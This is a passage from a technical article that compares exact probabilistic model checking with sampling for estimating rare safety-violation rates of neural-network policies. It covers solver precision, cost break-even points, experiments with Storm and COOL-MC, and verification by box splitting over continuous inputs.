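The violation state always has the value 1, and "done" always has 0. With one step left, "near" has the value 0.001 and "clear" has 0, because the robot can't get from "clear" to a violation in one step. With two steps left, the value of "clear" is $0.01\times0.001=0.00001$. With three, it is $0.01\times0.001+0.89\times0.00001=0.0000189$. The violation rate from "clear" is about 0.000061 for a 10-step episode and 0.000099 for a 50-step episode.

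If there is no time limit, the values no longer depend on $t$, and the recursion becomes a system of linear equations. Writing $x_c$ for "clear" and $x_n$ for "near":

$$x_c=0.89x_c+0.01x_n,\qquad x_n=0.999x_c+0.001$$

The first equation gives $x_n=11x_c$. Substituting this into the second gives $10.001x_c=0.001$, so

$$x_c=\frac{1}{10{,}001}\approx0.0001$$

An average episode enters "near" about 0.1 times, and each visit has a 0.001 chance of a violation, so a rough check gives about 0.0001 violations per episode. Naive sampling would need about 3.8 million episodes to estimate this rate to within 10%.

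A larger chain has one equation for each undecided state:

$$x=Ax+b$$

The matrix $A$ holds the transition probabilities between undecided states, and $b$ holds each state's probability of a violation on the next step. Before solving, the model checker finds every state from which no path leads to a violation and sets its value to 0. Without this step, a state that always transitions to itself would contribute the equation $x=x$, which any number satisfies. If episodes can start in several states, $p$ is the average of their values, weighted by the probability of starting in each.

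The amount of computation depends on the size of the chain. Building the chain takes about one policy query per reachable state, and the backward recursion takes one multiplication per transition for each time step. One model that Gross and colleagues tested, a small electricity grid, has 176 transitions, so computing the chance of a blackout within 1,000 steps takes 176,000 multiplications. The violation rate doesn't affect this count. If the robot's risk in "near" fell from 0.001 to $10^{-8}$, $p$ would fall to about $10^{-9}$, but the chain would have the same number of states and transitions.

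### Precision when the answer is tiny

A small $p$ can still cause problems in the numerical solution. Solving a million equations directly often takes too much computation, so model checkers usually approximate the answer in rounds. The simplest method, value iteration, starts with 1 for the violation state and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the update from the backward recursion. After $k$ rounds, each value is the probability of a violation within $k$ steps. The values rise towards the true answer, and the method usually stops once no value changes by more than a set tolerance.

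Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege showed in 2014 that a small change between rounds of value iteration doesn't guarantee a small error. In the robot example, each change is about 90% of the one before, so the remaining changes add up to about nine times the latest one. With an absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$, value iteration stops after 25 rounds and gives 0.0000918, which is 8% too low. The error is about eight times the tolerance.

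The same tolerance makes the result useless when the violation rate is $10^{-9}$. The first round raises the value of "near" from 0 to $10^{-8}$ and leaves "clear" at 0. No value has changed by more than $10^{-6}$, so the calculation stops and returns a violation rate of zero, as it would for a rate of $10^{-12}$.

A relative tolerance, which compares each change with the value itself, works much better here. With a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$, value iteration takes 113 rounds for either version of the robot, and the error is below 0.001%. But this rule can also stop too early. Suppose the robot leaves "clear" a million times less often, moving to "near" with probability $10^{-8}$ and to "done" with probability $10^{-7}$. The violation rate is still 1/10,001, because the ratio between the two exits hasn't changed. Value iteration now approaches this value so slowly that the relative rule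 stops it after about 950,000 rounds, with an estimate one eleventh of the true value.

Interval iteration avoids this by running a second calculation that starts at 1 in every undecided state and works down. The true value always lies between the two, so the solver can stop when the gap is small enough. For the original robot, narrowing the gap to a millionth of the answer takes about 222 rounds. At $p=10^{-9}$ it takes about 332, which is roughly 22 more for each tenfold drop in $p$. Sampling would need 100,000 times as many episodes for the same drop in $p$.

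The tester can also check an upper limit quickly. If one update raises none of the proposed values, each proposed value is at least as large as the true one. For the robot, the tester might propose 0.0001 for "clear" and 0.0011 for "near". One update gives 0.0001 and 0.0010999. Neither value has risen, so 0.0001 is a proven upper limit on the violation rate from "clear".

Another option is rational arithmetic, which stores every number as a fraction and would return exactly 1/10,001 here. For models with very small numbers, Storm's *Troubleshooting* page recommends a tighter precision setting or, better, exact rational numbers where Storm supports them. The page also warns that exact arithmetic can take much longer. One reason is that the numerators and denominators can gain many digits as the number of equations grows.

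The default settings are reasonable for ordinary probabilities, but they don't guarantee a bound on the error. PRISM's *Solution methods and options* says that the program stops when the relative change between rounds falls below $10^{-6}$, and ends with an error message if it hasn't converged after 10,000 rounds. In the slow robot example, the 10,000-round limit would prevent the wrong answer. PRISM also offers interval iteration, but the user has to select it. In Storm 1.11.1.1, the settings file for the MDP solver, *MinMaxEquationSolverSettings.cpp*, also has a default precision of $10^{-6}$, and the user has to turn on absolute error. Storm has since reached version 1.13.0, and it uses a separate linear-equation solver for Markov chains. A tester looking for a rate of $10^{-9}$ should therefore set the method, the tolerance and the type of error explicitly.

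Even a relative tolerance doesn't help if the tester gets the violation rate by subtracting the chance of staying safe from 1. If the chance of staying safe is about 0.999999999, a relative error of $10^{-6}$ in it becomes an absolute error of about $10^{-6}$ in the violation rate, a thousand times the rate itself. The tester should have the model checker compute the probability of a violation directly.

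Changing the tolerance doesn't always solve the problem, either. In *Rewards Precision* (2015), a thread on PRISM's user forum, a user with transition probabilities near $10^{-10}$ kept getting expected rewards of 0.0, even with tolerances as low as $10^{-60}$. Gethin Norman, one of PRISM's developers, suggested multiplying all the rewards by a constant and then dividing the answer by it, and this worked. A tester can compute a violation rate in the same way, by giving a reward of one billion for entering the violation state and dividing the expected reward by one billion to get $p$.

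### Experiments with neural-network policies

Gross and colleagues ran COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table gives each environment's size before and after they fixed the policy, and the time in seconds to build the chain and to solve it.

| Environment | Quantity computed | Result | MDP states | Chain states | Chain transitions | Build (s) | Solve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
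| Frozen Lake | Falling into the water | 0.18 | 17 | 14 | 34 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Smart Grid | Blackout within 1,000 steps | 0.02 | 271 | 40 | 176 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Stock Market | Making a loss | 0 | 14,760 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Taxi | Running out of fuel | 0 | 8,576 | 252 | 507 | 4.78 | 0 |
| Crazy Climber | Game over within 15 steps | 0 | 57,344 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 175 | 0 |
| James Bond | Game over within 15 steps | 0.23 | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
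| Collision, 10×10 | Expected time to a collision | 470.73 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision, 11×11 | Expected time to a collision | 546.18 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision, 12×12 | Expected time to a collision | Failed | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | Failed |

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Gross later computed that even the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822, so a failure rate of about 0.18 comes from the ice rather than from bad decisions by the network.

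In the collision environment, an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a grid. Without a fixed policy, Storm ran out of memory on the 10×10 version, whose MDP has 119 million transitions. Fixing the policy cut this to 29 million, and the computation finished. On the 12×12 grid, Storm took nearly two hours to build the chain and then failed while solving it.

Building the chain took far longer than solving it in every case that finished. Gross and Spieker's later experiments, on a machine with 16 GB of memory, suggest why. They measured the total time to build and solve each model in three ways:

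| Environment | Most probable action only | Stochastic policy | Whole environment, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 123 states, 2.5 s | 496 states, 11 s | 496 states, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 states, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 0.4 s |
| Avoidance | 625 states, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 2.0 s |

Avoidance, a smaller version of the collision task, took 22 minutes with the stochastic policy. Storm processed the same 15,625 states in two seconds without querying the policy, so nearly all the time went into querying the network and merging its outputs into the model. Faster software could probably reduce this a lot, because all the states on the list are already known and the network could process thousands of them at once.

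The "no policy" calculation gives the best or worst result that any policy could achieve, not the trained policy's violation rate. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, some policy is certain to reach the other side, but the trained policy succeeds only 70% of the time.

In Gross's 2026 paper, large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly instead of training them. Gross checked these networks with COOL-MC and Storm on MDPs of 17 to 16,496 states. One result shows why a tester can't replace $p$ with the share of states in which the policy chooses well. A taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel left. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, but it met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome. After a repair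 step raised this share to 98.4%, the network met the requirement with probability 0, because the taxi always ran into at least one of the remaining mistakes that did affect the outcome.

Gross set each pass mark $10^{-4}$ below the best possible probability to allow for Storm's numerical error. Where the best possible probability is 1, a policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes would still pass. That is fine for separating good networks from broken ones, but a test for one-in-a-million failures needs a much smaller margin.

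None of these experiments measured a rare violation. The smallest nonzero failure probability in the two results tables is 0.02, which could have been estimated by counting failures in a few thousand simulated episodes. The experiments do show that the method works on neural networks and how large a chain it can handle. The claim that it works equally well at $10^{-9}$ rests on the mathematics and on careful solver settings.

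### How the state space grows

The collision grid shows how quickly a finite environment can become too large. On a 10×10 grid, the agent and the two obstacles can each be in any of 100 cells, which gives $100^3$, or one million, states. A 12×12 grid has $144^3$, or about three million. Adding a third obstacle to the 10×10 grid would give 100 million states. At the speed Gross and colleagues measured, building that chain would take about three and a half days. It would have at least 2.9 billion transitions, which would fill about 47 GB at 16 bytes each.

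Model checkers can often avoid storing every state separately by using a decision diagram, which stores a repeated pattern only once. A decision diagram can describe a very large environment compactly if the same simple rules apply throughout. Storm has engines based on decision diagrams, and its documentation describes building a model this way as fast and memory-efficient if the model has some structure.

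A neural network can destroy much of that structure. A rule such as "brake if an obstacle is within two cells" applies to thousands of states at once, so a decision diagram can store it in a few nodes. A network usually doesn't come with such a rule, so the tester has to query it in each state. Even a mostly sensible policy may have scattered exceptions that each need their own entry. How much compression remains depends on the policy, but the number of queries doesn't shrink unless the tester can prove that a whole group of states leads to the same action.

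COOL-MC can also group several values of a feature, such as fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, and allow every action that the policy would choose at any of them. Solving the resulting MDP, which leaves some choices open, gives a lower and an upper limit on the violation rate. This is useful when the deployed system has only a rough fuel gauge, but the limits can be far apart. A tester who only needs to know whether $p$ is below some value may also not have to build the whole model. Storm's exploration engine examines parts of the model and can stop once those parts are enough to determine the answer to the required precision.

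Network size matters much less than environment size, because a larger network makes each query slower but doesn't add states. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025), the same procedure handled a cleaning-robot policy with four hidden layers of 512 neurons.

Exact enumeration requires discrete states and actions, so a policy that reads continuous sensor values needs the region-based methods described later. The policy must choose each action from its current input alone, or the tester must include the policy's memory in the state. A recurrent network's memory is a vector of numbers that may never repeat exactly, so the list of states may grow without end. The tester must also know the transition probabilities. In a board game they follow from the rules, but for a physical robot someone has to estimate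 them, and any error carries over into the computed violation rate.

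## Where enumeration becomes cheaper than sampling

Sampling takes more computation as violations get rarer, but enumeration doesn't, so every system small enough to enumerate has a break-even rate, $p^*$, at which the two methods take the same amount of computation. Below that rate, enumeration takes less, as long as it fits in memory.

### A finite list of inputs

Suppose a deterministic policy has $N$ equally likely inputs, $M$ of which lead to a violation, so that $p=M/N$. Checking every input takes $N$ policy queries and gives $p$ exactly. Estimating $p$ to within 10% by sampling takes about $384/p = 384N/M$ queries. Enumeration therefore takes fewer queries whenever fewer than about 384 inputs lead to a violation, however large $N$ is. With a million inputs, sampling would take about 19 million queries if 20 inputs lead to a violation, but only about 38,000 if 10,000 do.

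Some random draws repeat earlier ones. A tester who shuffles the list and works through it without repeats needs about

$$n\approx\frac{384N}{M+384}$$

queries for the same accuracy, which is never more than $N$. With 3,840 violating inputs on a very long list, this is 9% of the list. With 384 it is half, and with 100 it is 79%. If only one input violates, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the shuffled order, so the tester must check 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding it. (With repeats allowed, the same chance takes about $3N$ draws.) Finishing the list costs about 5% more and leaves no doubt.

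If some inputs are more likely than others, the tester can check the most likely ones first. The violation probability found so far is within 10% of the true value once the unchecked inputs have a total probability less than a tenth of it. The number of inputs checked by then replaces $N$ in the comparison with sampling, and it can be a small fraction of the total when the probabilities are very uneven.

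### The break-even rate for whole episodes

If an episode lasts $L$ steps and each step takes one policy query, sampling needs about $384L/p$ queries. Enumeration needs one query for each of the $N$ reachable states. Using the full sample-size formula and setting the two costs equal gives

$$\frac{z^2(1-p)}{r^2p}\,L=N\quad\Rightarrow\quad p^*=\frac{z^2L}{r^2N+z^2L}\approx\frac{z^2L}{r^2N}$$

The approximation holds when $p^*$ is small. For ±10% at 95% confidence, $p^*$ is about $384L/N$. With the computation that enumeration requires, the tester could run $N/L$ episodes. Enumeration takes less computation than sampling if those episodes would contain fewer than 384 violations on average.

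A tester who only wants to show that the rate is below some limit $p$ needs about $3/p$ episodes without a violation, or $3L/p$ queries. The break-even limit is then $3L/N$, which is 128 times lower than the break-even rate for a ±10% estimate. Sampling therefore takes fewer queries than enumeration over a much wider range, provided that the policy passes the test.

Policy queries aren't the only cost. Let $q$ be the cost of a query and $s$ the cost of simulating one step of the environment. On the enumeration side, let $b$ be the average number of transitions out of a state, $K$ the number of times the solver goes through the chain, and $m$ the cost of processing one transition once. Then

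$$p^*\approx\frac{z^2}{r^2}\cdot\frac{L\,(q+s)}{N\,(q+bKm)}$$

With a large network, $q$ is by far the largest term in both brackets, so the simpler formula is accurate. With a policy that needs very little compute, such as a lookup table, the solver accounts for most of the compute in enumeration. For episodes of fixed length, the backward recursion goes through the chain once per time step, so $K=L$ and the episode length cancels out. If simulating a step takes about as much compute as processing a transition, the break-even rate is then roughly 384 divided by the number of transitions in the chain, which can be thousands of times lower than $384L/N$.

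A simulator can also store the action a deterministic policy takes in each state and look it up when an episode returns to that state. Sampling then never takes more than $N$ queries, and once all the actions are stored, further episodes require only the simulation steps. This helps in small environments, where episodes keep returning to the same states.

### A robot among people

Suppose a robot moves on a 20 × 20 grid with $k$ people. At each step, every person independently stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell at random. A violation occurs if the robot and a person are in the same cell. The policy network sees everyone's position, always picks the same action in the same state, and has no memory. An episode lasts 100 steps.

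The robot and each of the $k$ people can be in any of 400 cells, so there are $400^{k+1}$ states. The figures in the table are calculated assuming 10 microseconds per query, one nanosecond per multiplication in the solver, and 8 bytes per stored value.

| People | States | Memory for one vector of values | Break-even rate for ±10% | Break-even limit for a clean run | Time to enumerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
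| 1 | 160,000 | 1.3 MB | 0.19 | 0.0019 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 64 million | 512 MB | 0.0006 | 0.0000047 | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 25.6 billion | 205 GB | $1.5\times10^{-6}$ | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | 3.4 days |
| 4 | 10.24 trillion | 82 TB | $4\times10^{-9}$ | $3\times10^{-11}$ | 3.9 years |

The two break-even columns are based only on the number of policy queries. Each extra person multiplies the number of states by 400 and so divides the break-even rate by 400.

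If the true violation rate is one in a million, estimating it to within 10% by sampling takes 38.4 billion queries, or about 4.4 days, regardless of how many people are on the grid. With two people, enumeration gives the exact answer in 12 minutes. With three, the two methods take about the same time, and with four, enumeration takes over 300 times as long. At a violation rate of 1%, sampling takes only about 40 seconds, so enumeration is worthwhile only with one person.

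The solving time depends on how the tester organises the calculation. With three people, each with five possible moves, every state has $5^3=125$ possible successors. Processing all 125 at each of the 100 time steps would take 3.7 days, on top of three days of queries, and would lower the break-even rate to about $7\times10^{-7}$. But the people move independently, so the solver can average over one person's moves at a time. That takes 15 multiplications per state instead of 125, which reduces the solving time to about 11 hours and gives a break-even rate of $1.3\times10^{-6}$, close to the figure in the table.

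Memory is the harder problem. With three people, one vector of values takes 205 GB, more than most workstations have. The solver needs a second vector while it updates the first, and another 26 GB to store the policy's action in each state so that it doesn't have to query the network again at every time step. Storing every transition explicitly, at 16 bytes each, would take 51 TB. At a violation rate of $10^{-7}$, enumeration needs about 15 times fewer queries than sampling, but a tester with 64 GB of memory can't run it this way. Sampling stores little more than the current state and the number of violations so far.

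The tester can reduce memory use in several ways. Single-precision numbers halve the size of each vector, and their rounding error is far too small to matter for a ±10% answer. The tester can also store the vectors on disk, though this slows the computation. If the policy's response doesn't depend on which person is in which position, the tester can merge states that differ only by swapping people. This reduces 25.6 billion states to 4.3 billion, and the vector to 34 GB. A trained network doesn't usually have this symmetry exactly, but a developer can build it in by sorting the people's positions before passing them to the network.

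### What published comparisons found

*Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* (Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006) used three case studies to extend a 2004 comparison of enumeration and sampling on continuous-time Markov chains, in which the time between transitions is also random.

| System | Question | Growth in states |
|---|---|---|
| Two queues in series, each holding up to $n$ messages | Is the chance that both fill up within a time limit below 0.5? | $n^2$ |
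| A server that polls $n$ stations in turn | Is the chance that it polls a waiting station within a time limit at least 0.5? | $n2^n$ |
| A robot crossing an $n\times n$ grid with a janitor in the way | Is the chance of arriving in time, while staying in regular contact with a base station, at least 0.9? | $n^3$ |

None of these systems contained a neural network, so simulating a step took little computation. In the paper's analysis, enumeration time is proportional to the number of steps times the number of transitions, and sampling time is proportional to the number of steps times the number of simulated runs. The number of steps cancels out, so apart from constant factors, the two methods take the same time when the number of runs equals the number of transitions, as in the case above where the policy takes little time to run.

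The experiments ran on a 500 MHz Pentium III with a 700 MB memory limit. On the first two systems, enumeration time grew in proportion to the number of states, and the largest models it could handle had about 27 million states. Sampling never ran out of memory. D'Argenio and colleagues describe models with billions of states as easy for sampling tools, because these tools don't have to store the state space.

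Younes and colleagues report one point at which enumeration and sampling took about the same time, for the polling system with 10 stations (on the order of 10,000 states) and a time limit of 40. Enumeration had an error tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Sampling had a $10^{-4}$ chance of error in each direction and an indifference region extending $7\times10^{-5}$ to each side of the threshold. Sampling was faster than enumeration with a wider region and slower with a narrower one.

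This crossing point doesn't carry over directly to rare violations. Younes and colleagues used Wald's sequential test to decide whether a probability was above or below a threshold. They didn't estimate the probability itself, because a good estimate is wasted effort if the probability is far from the threshold. This choice makes sampling look better than it would in an estimation problem. In their polling example, making the indifference region 100 times narrower took about 100 times as long, whereas making an estimate 100 times more precise takes 10,000 times as many runs. The thresholds were also far above the probabilities of rare violations, and most experiments used an indifference region 0.01 wide, which is 10,000 times a violation rate of one in a million.

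Later evidence comes from QComp, a competition for tools that analyse probabilistic models. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the 2019 edition compared nine tools on 100 problems, and the 2020 edition reused them but focused on how reliable the answers were. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) gives the 2019 limits as 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory per problem. A solver that stores three vectors of 8-byte values, as in the study by Younes and colleagues, could fit at most about 500 million states in that memory, which is enough for the robot with two people but not with three.

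Budde and colleagues report that sampling tools can easily beat exhaustive ones in such competitions when the rules accept statistical answers. Much of this advantage comes from the rules. Hartmanns (2021) lists the tolerances for the 2020 edition in *Competing with Probabilities*. Tools that guaranteed their answers had to achieve a relative error of $10^{-6}$, while statistical answers had a tolerance of 0.05, which his slide writes as an absolute difference. Hoeffding's bound gives that accuracy at 95% confidence after about 740 runs, whatever the size of the model, but a tolerance of 0.05 is far too loose for estimating the probability of rare violations.

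The choice of statistical method can also distort the comparison. Three of the tools that Budde and colleagues surveyed used Hoeffding's bound for a fixed number of runs. For an absolute error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, their recommended method, based on the Clopper–Pearson interval, needs at most 9,701 runs, about half as many as Hoeffding's bound requires. The difference is much larger for rare violations. A tester who used Hoeffding's bound to plan a ±10% estimate for the robot with three people would put the break-even rate at about 0.0008 instead of 0.0000015, and would choose enumeration in many cases where sampling takes less computation.

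Work on shields, which override a policy's risky actions, has used both methods. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the shield allows an action only if the probability of a later violation is small enough. When the environment's transition probabilities are known, the shield calculates this probability exactly, and the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of combined states of the environment and the detector. When the transition probabilities have to be learned from experience, the shield can either calculate the violation probability exactly from the learned model or estimate it by sampling from that model, which adds another chance of error. For tasks with image inputs, the system averages over simulated futures.

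A shield has to evaluate many different states, and one enumeration covers them all, which favours enumeration where it is feasible. But learning the transition probabilities first can take far more work than either method. The guarantee in *RECREG* requires visiting each state-action pair a number of times that grows as $(H/\varepsilon)^2$ times the number of states, where $H$ is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, a tenth of a one-in-a-million rate, $(H/\varepsilon)^2$ alone is $10^{18}$. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer visits may be enough in practice. Still, a tester who has only a simulator should normally estimate the violation rate directly instead of learning a model to enumerate.

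When Goodall and Belardinelli built their earlier shield for Atari games, they judged exact checking "much too big" and sampled futures from a learned model of the game instead. The console's memory holds 128 bytes, so it has $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, possible states. Even if only one in $10^{290}$ could occur during play, about $10^{18}$ would remain, and storing one value for each would take eight million terabytes.

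### What moves the break-even rate

The table shows how changing one condition affects the break-even rate for the robot with three people. As before, the rate is based only on policy queries.

| Condition | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| ±10% at 95% confidence, 100-step episodes | $1.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| ±50% instead of ±10% | $6\times10^{-8}$ |
| ±1% instead of ±10% | $1.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| Episodes of 1,000 steps | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ |
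| A policy that treats all people alike | $9\times10^{-6}$ |
| A separate rate for each of the robot's 400 starting cells | $6\times10^{-4}$ |
| Detecting a 10% improvement between two policies | $6\times10^{-6}$ |

The computation needed for sampling grows with the square of the accuracy required, while enumeration needs very little extra computation to be more accurate. Parker, Norman and colleagues noted in slides for the 2004 version of their comparison, *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, that reducing the numerical error to $10^{-10}$ had no noticeable effect on speed. The break-even rate for ±10% is therefore the wrong one for a tester who only wants to know whether a rate is nearer to $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$.

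**Episode length.** Longer episodes increase the computation needed for sampling, but they don't add states to enumerate if the policy doesn't take the time as an input. The solver may not need all the extra time steps either. In the queueing example, Younes and colleagues found that enumeration time stopped growing once the chain reached a steady state, while the simulated runs kept getting longer. Sampling takes less computation if most episodes end early, so $L$ should be the average episode length, not the maximum.

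**Time per query.** The simple formula assumes that a query takes the same time in both methods. This may not be true of current software. In the collision experiments with COOL-MC described earlier, building the chain took about 3 milliseconds per state. If a fast simulator can query the same network in 10 microseconds, enumeration takes about 300 times as long per query, and the break-even rate is 300 times lower. Querying the network in batches would remove much of this difference.

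Sampling is easy to spread over many machines because episodes are independent. Younes and colleagues report a speed-up nearly proportional to the number of processors. The policy queries in an enumeration are just as easy to divide, but the solver's machines have to exchange values after every time step. With 1,000 machines, the robot's 25.6 billion queries take about four minutes, while solving the chain on a single machine still takes 11 hours. In that time, sampling on all 1,000 machines could estimate a rate of about $10^{-8}$, so the break-even rate in elapsed time is about 130 times lower than on one machine. The total amount of computing is the same, so the lower break-even rate matters only if the tester is short of time rather than money.

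Sampling can use one set of episodes to count collisions, near misses and late arrivals, although the rarest of them determines how many episodes are needed. Enumeration can also reuse its policy queries, but it has to solve the chain again for each kind of violation. For the robot with three people, solving for ten kinds would take about 4.4 days instead of 11 hours, and the break-even rate would fall by about half. Enumeration needs more memory for rules that depend on the past. One rule that Goodall and Belardinelli tested requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and a detector for it has 31 states. A similar rule for the robot could increase the vector from 205 GB to over 6 TB, while a simulator would need only one extra counter.

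**Several starting states.** The solver computes a value for every state, so one run gives a tester the violation rate from each starting state. Sampling needs a new set of episodes for each one. Budde and colleagues say their sampling tool doesn't support models with several starting states because analysing each one separately would defeat the method's scalability. But if the tester only wants the average rate over a distribution of starting states, one set of episodes is enough, with a new starting state drawn for each episode.

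Further training can change the policy's action in any state, so both methods have to query each new checkpoint from scratch. Enumeration can reuse the environment's transition probabilities, and if the solver is iterative, it can start from the previous checkpoint's values. Its main advantage is in comparing checkpoints, because subtracting two exact values gives the difference directly. Detecting a 10% reduction by sampling takes about four times as many episodes per checkpoint as a ±10% estimate.

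**Unreachable states.** The $N$ in the formula counts only the states that the policy can reach. For the taxi policy in the earlier experiments, using the number of states in the whole environment would have underestimated the break-even rate by a factor of 34.

### Choosing a method

Because the tester doesn't know $p$, the procedure below uses the cost of enumeration as a spending limit for sampling.

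1. Decide what the test has to show. If it only has to show that the violation rate is below a limit, compare $3L/p$ queries with $N$, using the limit as $p$. If sampling is cheaper, run the clean-episode test first.
2. Check that enumeration is possible. The states must be discrete, the transition probabilities known, and the policy available for queries in any state. Otherwise, sample.
3. Find the number of reachable states. Multiplying the number of values that each variable can take gives an upper limit. If this is too large, run the search for reachable states and stop when the list exceeds the available memory. Allow at least 16 bytes per state for two vectors, plus space for the actions and any transitions that the solver stores. If the problem doesn't fit, sample.
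4. Estimate the full cost of enumeration, including the solver, from a trial on a few thousand states.
5. For a ±10% estimate, sample until there are 384 violations or until sampling has cost as much as enumeration would. If the violations come first, report the estimate. Otherwise, enumerate.

Step 5 never takes more than about twice as long as the faster method. If sampling reaches 384 violations before the query limit, the tester doesn't need to run enumeration. If it doesn't, enumeration would have been faster, and the two together take about twice as long as enumeration alone. For the robot with two people, sampling would stop after 64 million queries, or about 11 minutes. If the true rate is one in a million, it will probably have found no violations by then, and enumeration will take another 12 minutes. Sampling alone would take more than four days to reach 384 violations.

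With a budget of $B$ queries, neither method is feasible when $N$ is greater than $B$ and the violation rate is below about $384L/B$. Ten billion queries, which take a little over a day at 10 microseconds each, are too few to enumerate the robot's states with three people or to measure a rate below about four in a million to within 10%. For lower rates, the tester has to accept a less precise answer or use one of the methods described later that make violations more frequent in the sample and correct for the change.

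## Policies with continuous inputs: measuring the unsafe region

The robot on the grid had few enough states that a tester could query its policy in each one. A policy that reads distances, speeds or camera images has too many possible inputs to check them all. Two distances stored as 32-bit numbers have up to $1.8\times10^{19}$ combinations, and checking them at 10 microseconds each would take nearly six million years. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades has about $10^{17{,}000}$ possible values.

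Enumeration is still possible if the tester can classify a whole region of inputs at once. A neural-network verifier takes a box, meaning a range for each input variable, and tries to prove that the policy acts safely everywhere in it or unsafely everywhere in it. If the box contains both safe and unsafe inputs, the tester splits it in two and runs the verifier on each half. The unsafe boxes' share of the total volume is the probability that a uniformly random input leads to an unsafe action.

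### How a verifier settles a box

Suppose a policy reads a distance $d$ and a speed $v$, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and brakes whenever the score $\max(0,\,d-v)-0.2$ is negative. Everywhere in the box with $d$ from 0 to 0.25 and $v$ from 0.5 to 1, $d-v$ lies between −1 and −0.25, so the maximum is 0 and the score is −0.2. This single calculation shows that the policy brakes at every input in the box.

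This technique is called interval arithmetic. In a larger network, the computed ranges are often wider than the true ones, because the calculation treats quantities as independent when they aren't. For example, it gives $d-d$ a range of −0.25 to 0.25, although $d-d$ is always 0. The verifier may therefore fail to prove that a safe box is safe. Smaller boxes give tighter ranges, so a verifier can keep splitting boxes until it reaches a definite answer, but this can take exponential time.

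### Adding up the boxes

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, built an exact counting algorithm on such a verifier. For each box, the algorithm checks whether any input leads to a violation. If none does, the box is safe. Otherwise it checks whether any input is safe, and if none is, the box is unsafe. If the box contains both kinds of input, the algorithm splits it in half and repeats the checks on each half.

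Their example is a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, where a negative output counts as a violation. Rounding the inputs to two decimals gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, of which 8,951 are violations. The following splits produce that count:

| Range of $x_1$ | Range of $x_2$ | Inputs on the grid | Share of the area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 5,151 | 0.5 | Unsafe |
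| 0 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 1 | 2,550 | 0.25 | Unsafe |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.49 | 1,250 | 0.125 | Unsafe |
| 0 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.49 | 1,250 | 0.125 | Safe |

The violation rate on the grid is 8,951/10,201, or 87.7%. Without rounding, the unsafe areas add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, or 87.5%. The calculation takes only 13 calls to the verifier, because the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs runs exactly along the splits.

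### What drives the cost

Counting the violating inputs is #P-hard. Marzari and colleagues proved this by turning a logic formula into a network so that each solution of the formula becomes exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count the formula's solutions quickly, and no known method does that.

In practice, a larger network makes each call to the verifier slower, while the number of calls depends mostly on the boundary of the unsafe region. Large boxes far from the boundary can be classified as entirely safe or unsafe, but a box that straddles it has to be split repeatedly. The number of small boxes needed to cover the boundary grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions.

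The table shows this for a violation rate of one in a million. It gives the approximate number of boxes that straddle the boundary once their total volume falls to $2\times10^{-7}$, which is small enough to give the rate to within 10%. The calculation assumes equal-sided boxes and a verifier that settles every box that doesn't straddle the boundary.

| Inputs | Shape of the unsafe region | Undecided boxes | Samples for the same accuracy |
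|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Disc | 100 | 384 million |
| 3 | Ball | 10,000 | 384 million |
| 5 | Ball | 240 million | 384 million |
| 10 | Ball | $7\times10^{20}$ | 384 million |
| 2 | Thin diagonal strip | 80 million | 384 million |

Sampling takes $384/p$ queries whatever the number of inputs or the shape of the region. The number of boxes needed for box splitting hardly depends on $p$ if the unsafe region is compact. If a disc-shaped unsafe region shrinks to a thousandth of its area, box splitting needs about ten more splits to locate it and then about the same number of boxes around its edge, whereas sampling needs a thousand times as many queries. With two or three inputs, box splitting can therefore take far less computation than sampling when violations are rare. With ten inputs, it is impractical unless the boundary is simple or the verifier can use better shapes than equal-sided boxes.

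### Exact and approximate counts in experiments

Marzari and colleagues tested their algorithm on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, counting any output of zero or less as a violation. They also tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The property they tested required that a network never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The table shows results for a selection of the networks, along with those of CountingProVe, their approximate counter.

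| Network | Inputs | Exact violation rate | Exact counting time | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| Model_2_56 | 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
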